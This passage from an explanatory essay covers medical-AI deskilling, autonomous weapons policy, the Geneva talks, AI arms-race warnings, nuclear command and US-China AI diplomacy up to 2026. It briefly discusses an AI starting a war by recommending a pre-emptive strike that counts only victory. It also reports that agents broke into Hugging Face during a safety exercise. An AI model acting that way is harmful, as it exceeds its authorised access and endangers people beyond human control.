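| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but it didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, however, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a rise of about an eighth, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. These doctors may have paid little attention to the software and so had little to lose when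 it was removed.

Trainees may even benefit from the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who had trained with it later got better results, though they studied only six people. So the evidence supports Kissinger's fear as a possibility but not as a general rule.

In 2019, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had proposed human involvement in reading X-rays as a safeguard. A loss of skill could weaken it, because a doctor who can no longer see what the software misses would meet the requirement without making the patient any safer. A hospital could check for this by having its doctors occasionally read X-rays without the software and recording what they find.

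## Officers and diplomats on weapons that choose their own targets

General Paul Selva wanted to keep the decision to kill away from machines. As vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2015 to 2019, he was the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces. In a 2016 talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he called the problem the "Terminator conundrum", after the films. The armed forces already had uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, but a person always steered them remotely. Engineers could now build versions that steered themselves, and Selva asked how anyone would know "what is in that vehicle's mind", Garamone reported in *Vice Chairman*.

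The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that certain sea mines already worked this way. Selva replied that people write a mine's code and set the conditions under which it explodes. But people write the code of every autonomous weapon, so his reply doesn't distinguish the mine from the machine he was worried about. A better distinction is how much the people who release the weapon can foresee. A mine stays in one place and responds to one kind of sound, while a drone that searches a city for armed men will meet situations its programmers never considered.

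Selva supported military AI that advised people. In the same talk, he said the United States had to build learning programs to sort its intelligence because analysts had too much to read. In another 2016 remark, he described technologies that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy" as a bright line that the military was not willing to cross (Scharre, 2017, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*).

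### The question about less scrupulous enemies

On 18 July 2017, three days after Musk warned the governors, Selva appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was considering him for a second term (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva*, 2017). Senator Gary Peters of Michigan said that America's adversaries often did not share its moral concerns, and mentioned a report that Russia wanted weapons that could use a neural network to identify and attack targets. He asked Selva about this and about the future of the Pentagon's own policy.

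Selva expected a "raucous debate" in the department about taking humans out of the decision to kill, and said he favored keeping them in it. He said that American forces take their values to war, and that the laws of war require them to use force proportionately and to discriminate between targets. He also feared unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control". He thought that danger was a long way off but needed immediate attention.

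The legal argument depends on the claim that machines judge worse than people. If a program became better than a tired 20-year-old soldier at telling fighters from civilians, the same argument would start to favour the program. Selva's appeal to values would still apply, because someone can believe that a human being should answer for every killing even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

Selva gave Peters only a partial answer about adversaries. He said the United States would still have to study such weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses, but he did not say what he would do if an enemy's weapons worked well and reacted faster than his own. Earlier that morning he had told another senator that defending computer networks by machine, without waiting for people, was "an absolute requirement". He was therefore willing to let machines act alone where speed was essential, as long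 as they were not deciding to take a life.

### What the Pentagon's rule requires

Peters had described the policy, Directive 3000.09, as a promise that no machine would take lethal action without a human in the loop, and said it would expire that year. Selva corrected neither statement and spoke of "keeping that restriction". Journalists made the same mistake. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

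The expiry date was also wrong. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required officials to reissue, cancel or confirm the policy within five years, by November 2017. If they did nothing, it would not lapse until November 2022. The department amended the, policy on 8 May 2017, two months before the hearing, and the amended version gives no expiry date.

The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. A commander who decides to send a weapon into a particular area for an hour has exercised judgement, even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Three senior officials must also approve any autonomous weapon the department wants to build, before development formally begins and again before the weapon goes into service, unless the weapon is exempt.

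One of the three is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so Selva could have refused to approve any autonomous weapon that came up for review. He was partly responsible for applying the restriction he defended. The Directive did not require the next vice chairman to agree with him.

The US Department of Defense revised its autonomous weapons policy on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, annotated the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) and found the review process essentially unchanged. He had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, so he knew the policy well but was not a neutral judge of it. The table applies the 2023 text to some typical cases.

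| Weapon | Treatment under the 2023 Directive |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets its operator has picked | No senior review |
| Ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No senior review |
| The same defences protecting a vessel with no crew | No senior review (the 2012 version required it) |
| Drone that hunts for enemy radars unsupervised | Senior approval before development and before use |
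| Weapon that selects people to kill, even with an operator supervising | Senior approval before development and before use |
| Mines and cyber weapons | Outside the Directive |

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. A weapon must now stay within the area its commander intended, as well as the time frame, and if it can't, it must break off or seek an operator's input. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new approval. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology. Other changes loosened the policy. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Supervisors no longer need to be at the same site as the defensive weapons they oversee, although people on site can switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

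Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new text kept the main loophole of the old one, which lets certain high-level officials waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. The procedure had therefore not been tested in practice, and outsiders can't tell whether the armed forces had built nothing that needed approval in seven years or had classed everything they built as exempt.

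By 2026 the Pentagon was preparing for the weapons Selva had opposed. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described the document in June. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. It says that faster wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Peters had raised this possibility, but Selva had still opposed such weapons. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

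A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, which the Directive does not require, so it can change without anyone breaking a rule.

The policy may also change. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and told the defence secretary to update departmental policy. The following month, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed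 the command in October, and that by December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute's letter of July 2015 warned mainly that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Its signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare materials, so the signatories expected that once a major power began to build them, every other serious military would follow and the weapons would reach the black market. The signatories called the weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and thought they would suit assassins, dictators and anyone who wanted to kill the members of one ethnic group. Joy had made much the same argument about engineered germs.

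The letter's signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excluded missile defences, and the letter also excluded remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles whose targets people choose. Nobody had agreed on how much control is meaningful, and governments later spent years on that question.

Musk, Wozniak and Hawking signed the letter, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, LeCun and Horvitz. LeCun and Horvitz both doubted that AI would ever try to take over, but signing did not contradict that view, because a weapon can kill the wrong people without having goals of its own. The letter is the clearest case in these years of non-specialists and leading researchers giving the same warning.

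The second letter, released in August 2017, came from the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Toby Walsh, who had called Musk's speech to the governors alarmist a month before, organised it. The founders wrote to the governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. They warned of wars too fast for people to follow, of terrorists and despots using autonomous weapons, and of hackers turning the weapons against their owners. They implored governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers but did not call for a ban, which allowed people who disagreed about the remedy to sign. Newspapers nevertheless reported the letter as a call for a ban.

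Governments began discussing the weapons informally in Geneva in 2014, before either letter, and agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of experts. The group was due to meet for the first time on the day the founders' letter appeared, but the meeting slipped to November because several governments had not paid their contributions. The letters brought the subject a great deal of publicity and made it harder for officials to dismiss the weapons as science fiction, since the people who would have to build the technology were asking for limits.

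### Guterres and the Geneva talks

In September 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that autonomous weapons could set off new arms races and make it unclear who was responsible for what they did. In November, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them.

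Guterres's moral objection is the same as Selva's, and better engineering does not resolve it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has relied more on a practical objection. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. But the law requires that person to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The harm of an attack is hard to weigh when its place and time are unknown. Limits on where a weapon may go and how long it may search would reduce this problem, and the 2023 Directive requires such limits.

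The Cipher Brief counted 86 countries at the November 2017 talks and reported that most wanted a legally binding process to keep "meaningful human control". It also reported distrust among states that could feed an arms race. By April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of private groups, listed 26 states in favour of a ban. Few were building such weapons. China was on the list but wanted to ban only their use, which would have left it free to develop and stockpile them. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed negotiating a treaty.

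The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of those five could block a treaty. Supporters turned to the General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but aren't binding. In November 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on the urgency of the problem, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had asked governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026.

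### The case for allowing the weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could spare civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, pointed out that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which machines do not feel. A robot can also wait to be shot at before it fires, because losing it costs only money. The US government similarly argued at the Geneva talks in 2018 that better sensors and guidance had already made some weapons less dangerous to bystanders.

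Much of this is an argument for good sensors. A program that spots a child near the target can warn a human operator, who can then call off the attack, so armies can use better sensors without giving up the human decision. Precision helps a weapon hit its chosen target, but it does not protect a man who is trying to surrender if the program has chosen him. A fault in a program is also present in every weapon that runs it, whereas a soldier who misjudges makes one mistake. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) asked whether machines would make war more humane or lead to more accidents and less responsibility. He thought the question was hard to answer because the technology kept changing.

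Speed is a much better argument for letting weapons choose their own targets, at least in defence. A missile that travels a kilometre a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away will arrive in half a minute. If someone had to approve each shot, a ship and its crew could be lost. Scharre noted in 2017 that more than thirty countries already had defences, such as the ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot, that could fire at incoming threats automatically while people supervised. Even so, these systems make mistakes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified a British and an American jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen, although operators were supervising.

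Speed is a weaker argument for autonomy when the weapon is attacking. Scharre gave the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area looking for enemy radars and destroys any it finds without human approval. Israel had sold it to five countries, including China, which had reportedly copied it. A drone that can circle for hours usually has time to get approval, unless the enemy has jammed its radio. Jamming is a serious military reason for autonomy in both offence and defence.

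Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, was most worried about rivals. Scharre (2018) quotes his prediction of August 2016 that other countries would build the weapons, would be less constrained than the United States, and would leave it at "a fundamental disadvantage" unless it did the same. Kendall was then another of the three officials whose approval an autonomous weapon needed, so two of them disagreed in public. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* reported that Selva had told the senators he found Kendall's argument "very compelling". According to the transcript, Selva never mentioned Kendall. He used those words about what AI could do for the speed and accuracy of command. (John Allen, the retired Marine general, built his own warning around the speed of automated combat.)

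Kendall's point supports a treaty as well as an arms programme, since a treaty that everyone obeyed would remove the disadvantage. It counts against a treaty only if rivals would cheat without being caught, which is quite likely. A drone that needs permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. Kissinger and his co-authors saw the same difficulty with AI and arms control in general.

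Treaties without inspectors have a mixed record. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. But the convention under which the Geneva talks are held has had a protocol against blinding lasers since 1995, also without inspections, and no army has made such lasers a standard weapon. Armies had little need for them, whereas many now want autonomous drones. A ban would therefore work best on the least useful weapons, and perhaps on large sales, which are hard to hide.

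### Battlefield use and the talks of 2026

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a panel of UN experts wrote that forces allied with the government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of the drones had chosen its own target or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to pick the target.

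The war in Ukraine has involved many more drones and raised similar doubts. Some can keep following a target after jamming cuts their radio link, but if a pilot chose the target first, the weapon does not fit the definition. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, by November 2026 activists were claiming only that drones had struck independently in a few places, and that widespread use had not begun. Anews adds that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A wrecked drone may show what it could do, but the record of whether anyone approved its last strike would usually be in the attacker's files. There is good evidence that armies have the technology, but much weaker evidence of how often they have let it choose targets.

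Support for rules was still overwhelming in 2026. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that on 29 October, 163 states voted at the UN to negotiate rules, 5 voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and 9 abstained. China, which abstained, says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position a French researcher called deliberately ambiguous. The count had hardly changed since 2023, though governments were now voting for negotiations, a more demanding request. Four of the five opponents had also voted against a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

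The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Their experts had already settled the elements of a possible agreement, but not whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding text. Ukraine depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, but according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), it was among the states that supported a binding protocol or would accept one.

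The talks ended early on 21 November with a promise to keep working for two more years. Farge attributed this outcome partly to Russian opposition (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The experts may now draft an agreement and recommend whether to make it binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, had therefore missed his deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded before the year was out (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

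The two-year mandate goes further than the talks had before, because governments have agreed to write a text. The talks still require consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding text in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty would probably be stronger, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier bans.

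## Warnings about rivalry between states

Warnings about rivalry over AI can support opposite policies. In 2017 Elon Musk warned that competition over AI could cause a world war, which would give governments a reason to slow down together. John Allen, and later a national commission under Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, warned that the United States could lose the competition, which would give it a reason to speed up. Both warnings could be right, because a rival's lead can endanger a country, and so can the country's own efforts to prevent that lead.

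### Putin's remark and Musk's reply

Vladimir Putin spoke about AI on 1 September 2017 in an open science lesson for Russian schoolchildren, described in TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He said that AI offered colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

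The rest of the lesson attracted less notice. Putin also thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how, according to AP's *Putin* (2017). Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some excitable outlets had presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world. A contributor to an LSE blog later suggested that Putin might have meant the rise of new business and social leaders. That reading is too kind, since AAP's *Putin* (2017) reports that he also expected drones to fight future wars and thought that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender.

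Musk replied on Twitter three days later that he thought national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3" (The Moscow Times, 2017). He added that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most probable path to victory. Gajanan (2017) compared this to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

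TurnTo23's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* reported that Musk ranked North Korea low among the risks to civilisation, even though it was testing nuclear weapons that weekend. He thought launching a missile would be suicide for the country's leaders. He did not explain why he trusted deterrence to restrain a dictator but not a machine.

A simplified version of an argument by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), shows when a government might prefer to strike first. Suppose it thinks its enemy is about to attack with probability *p*. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers a loss *L*, so the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. If it strikes first, it suffers a certain loss *F*, because the enemy will hit back with whatever survives. Striking first looks better only when *p* is greater than *F*/*L*.

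As long as both sides have missile submarines that nobody can find, *F* is nearly as large as *L*. If *F* is 90 per cent of *L*, a government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before a first strike made sense. AI could change this by finding the submarines, which would lower *F*, or by mistaking a military exercise for preparations to attack, which would raise *p*. A program whose only objective was victory would not count its own side's dead, so *F* would be close to zero in its calculations and it might recommend a strike on slight suspicion. This last case fits Musk's wording best, and it is one reason a machine might be harder to deter than a dictator who wants to live.

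An AI that recommended a launch could cause one only if somebody had given it control of weapons or leaders accepted its advice. Musk did not explain why a government would do either.

Putin's sentence also suggests how war could start without a machine making a mistake. A state that believes the winner of the AI race will rule the world has a reason to attack whoever is ahead before they win, even if the belief is false. It may well be false, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe.

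### Hyperwar

Allen had commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain had founded SparkCognition, an AI company. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in *Proceedings* in July 2017, two months before Musk's posts, and gives speed as the reason for handing decisions to machines. In its opening scene, an American destroyer fails to notice a cyberattack on its sensors and defences, and a swarm of drones then hits the nearly helpless ship in waves. C4ISRNET (2017) described the article's imagined wars, in which autonomous weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks act in real time without waiting for people.

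The two men defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in a passage that the American Security Project quotes. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is, chooses what to do, does it, and then looks again. A pilot who completes this cycle faster than an opponent forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. If software takes over the whole cycle, it takes almost no time, and a side that still waits for people will lose. According to MeriTalk (2018), the word "hyperwar" dates at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once.

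Allen wanted the United States to win such a war more than he wanted to prevent it. According to NSI, he told military planners in a 2021 talk that moving quickly through the loop should be critical to American strategy. The summary of the same session in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) calls for "safer, more explainable AI systems" to keep the country's competitive edge. Officers can use explanations to test a system before a battle or investigate it afterwards, but if the battle lasts seconds, they won't have time to read an explanation and stop the system from making a mistake.

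Husain and Allen expected AI to minimise human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires. This seems too broad, because ships still take days to cross an ocean, armies need fuel, and a government has to decide what it is fighting for. Extreme speed is more likely in short bursts, such as an exchange of missiles or an attack on a network. *On War and Hyperwar* argues that discussions of future war too often consist of speculation inspired by science fiction, and Allen and Husain's destroyer was fictional. Husain also ran a company that stood to gain if armed forces bought more AI.

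Even short bursts of automated reactions could be dangerous. On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the main American share indices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes before recovering most of the loss. The recovery began after an exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Paul Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Two armies would have no exchange to impose a pause, so they would have to agree on one in advance or build it into their systems. Either would reduce the speed that Allen thought decisive.

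### The national security commission

Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill to create an AI commission in March 2018, two months before Kissinger's essay calling for one went online. Kissinger can't have inspired the bill, which became law in August as part of the annual defence act, but he may have helped to make the idea respectable. He had asked for a presidential commission to develop a national vision, whereas Congress asked its commissioners what the United States had to do to advance AI for national security and defence. The commissioners therefore started from the assumption that the country should be advancing it.

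The commission opened its final report, published on 1 March 2021, by stating that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

| What the commission found | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade | Double government spending on non-military AI research every year, to reach $32 billion in 2026 |
| The United States depended on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips | Build factories at home and stay at least two generations of chips ahead of China |
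| The armed forces were slow to adopt AI | Make them ready to use it widely by 2025 |
| The government had too few people with technical skills | Found an academy to train digital civil servants, and admit more skilled immigrants |
| Automated weapons could escalate a crisis by accident | Discuss the danger with Russia and China, and keep nuclear decisions with people |

The commissioners accepted much of Allen's argument. They wrote that defending without AI against an enemy operating at machine speed would be "an invitation to disaster". They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to honour one and knew of no way to verify compliance.

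The finding about chips was the most solid, because anyone could check where the factories were and how close Taiwan is to China. The forecast about China was a judgement, and some of the people making it had a commercial interest. The 15 commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sold computing services to the government or hoped to. That is a reason to look closely at their recommendation to spend more on AI, though it doesn't make them wrong about China.

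The commissioners explained what the United States might suffer if it fell behind, including cyberattacks, disinformation and defeat in battle, but said much less about how China would behave if it believed it was falling permanently behind. This is a gap in their argument, because a lead can deter an attack but can also encourage one if it seems about to become decisive.

### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

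In August 2019, Adam Lowther of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute and Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology discussed the pressure for speed in decisions about nuclear weapons in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", published on the website War on the Rocks. A ballistic missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time, officers must detect it and tell the president, who must decide on a response and give the order. Lowther and McGiffin feared that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons would leave too little time for this. They suggested that the president might have to choose responses in advance and that an AI system would detect an attack, decide which response applied and direct the forces.

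The title comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system that began operating in the 1980s. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the high command, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the means to launch. By most accounts, those officers still had to make the final decision. Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to fire at the first warning.

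That defence does not cover what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Perimeter waited for explosions, whereas a system meant to save minutes would have to rely on warnings, which can be false. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. A program following decisions made in advance would have been safe only if its designers had allowed for such an error.

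The United States could also rely on its missile submarines to deal with the shortage of time. An enemy can't expect to destroy them at sea, so a president who waits can still retaliate. The president and the means of sending orders must survive, but bunkers, aircraft and deputies with clear authority can help with that without letting a computer decide whether to retaliate.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal within weeks. His rejection carries particular weight because his job was to get the armed forces to use more AI. He said that nobody supported this more strongly than he did, but he made an exception for nuclear command and called the choice to use nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision".

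The commission agreed with him in 2021. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Including "informing" matters because a president who gives the order personally may still be acting on a false warning from a program.

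On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia did not join the statement, which was the first of its kind by a Chinese leader. It addresses Musk's fear that an AI could start a war by itself, at least with nuclear weapons, but it does not mention AI that advises leaders. Neither government had announced a plan to automate the decision, so the promise required little change, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

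### Chip controls and the American lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, which had been the commission's target. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

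By November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, but said it was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build up its own industry. Export controls may therefore have slowed China while giving it a stronger reason to do without American suppliers. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States still had an advantage in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

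This gives some support to the commission's view that policy could preserve a lead, though nobody can know how far China would have got without the controls. It doesn't show that the lead made war less likely. The controls also haven't led to the war that someone worried about a cornered rival might have feared. Beijing has protested and threatened countermeasures. It did so again after Washington tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Three days later, Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on friendly terms.

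### American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are very similar, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

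The channel is meant for something close to Musk's scenario, in which a machine starts a conflict that no leader ordered. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would struggle to tell an accident from an attack, and a quick message from Washington might help.

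Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before such a message could be sent, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The receiving government also has to answer and believe the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

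Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

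A drone that chose its own target would break the agreement under the first half of that sentence but might not under the second, since one drone strike is hardly a major action. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Until they publish a text, the agreement is known mainly from Bessent's description of the conversation.

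Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen. The three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the other points as reform of the United Nations, more fuel and limits on international courts, none of which concerns AI. The promises about AI were less exact than the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February.

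Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump, back in Washington, spoke of "joint guardrails" and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The second remark is close to what Putin had told the schoolchildren nine years earlier. Bessent saw no conflict between racing and agreeing to keep people involved, and for nuclear launch he is probably right, since neither side gains much by automating it. The same promise seems less likely to hold in a battle that one side is losing because its officers are too slow.

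### Evidence on racing and restraint

The absence of a war between the United States and China since 2017 is very little evidence about whether the warnings were right, because such wars were rare before anyone worried about AI. Older arms races offer more cases. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted each pair of countries in the two world wars separately, so a few large wars supplied most of his cases. Paul Diehl measured the build-ups differently in 1983 and found a much weaker link. States also arm because they expect to fight, so even a strong correlation would not show that the arming caused the war.

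The Cold War has examples that support both sides of the argument. The United States began placing new medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty that eliminated the whole class. This suggests that racing can produce restraint, although Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in between, may have mattered more than the missiles. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing one another, and dangerous encounters then became much less common. Those rules needed no inspectors, because each captain could see whether the other ship was obeying them. An agreement on how AI-controlled ships and drones behave near a rival's forces could work the same way, but a promise about their software could not.

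Supporters of racing would have better evidence if a growing American lead made China more willing to accept limits or made it stop adding to its nuclear forces. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and by late 2026 it had more than 600 warheads, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. The chip controls did not halt this expansion, which was under way before they were imposed. Satellite photographs showed hundreds of new missile silos under construction in 2021.

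Supporters of restraint would need to show that using the incident channel in a real emergency had changed what one side did next. Records of false alarms would also help if they showed that officers had more time to check a warning after an agreement than before it.

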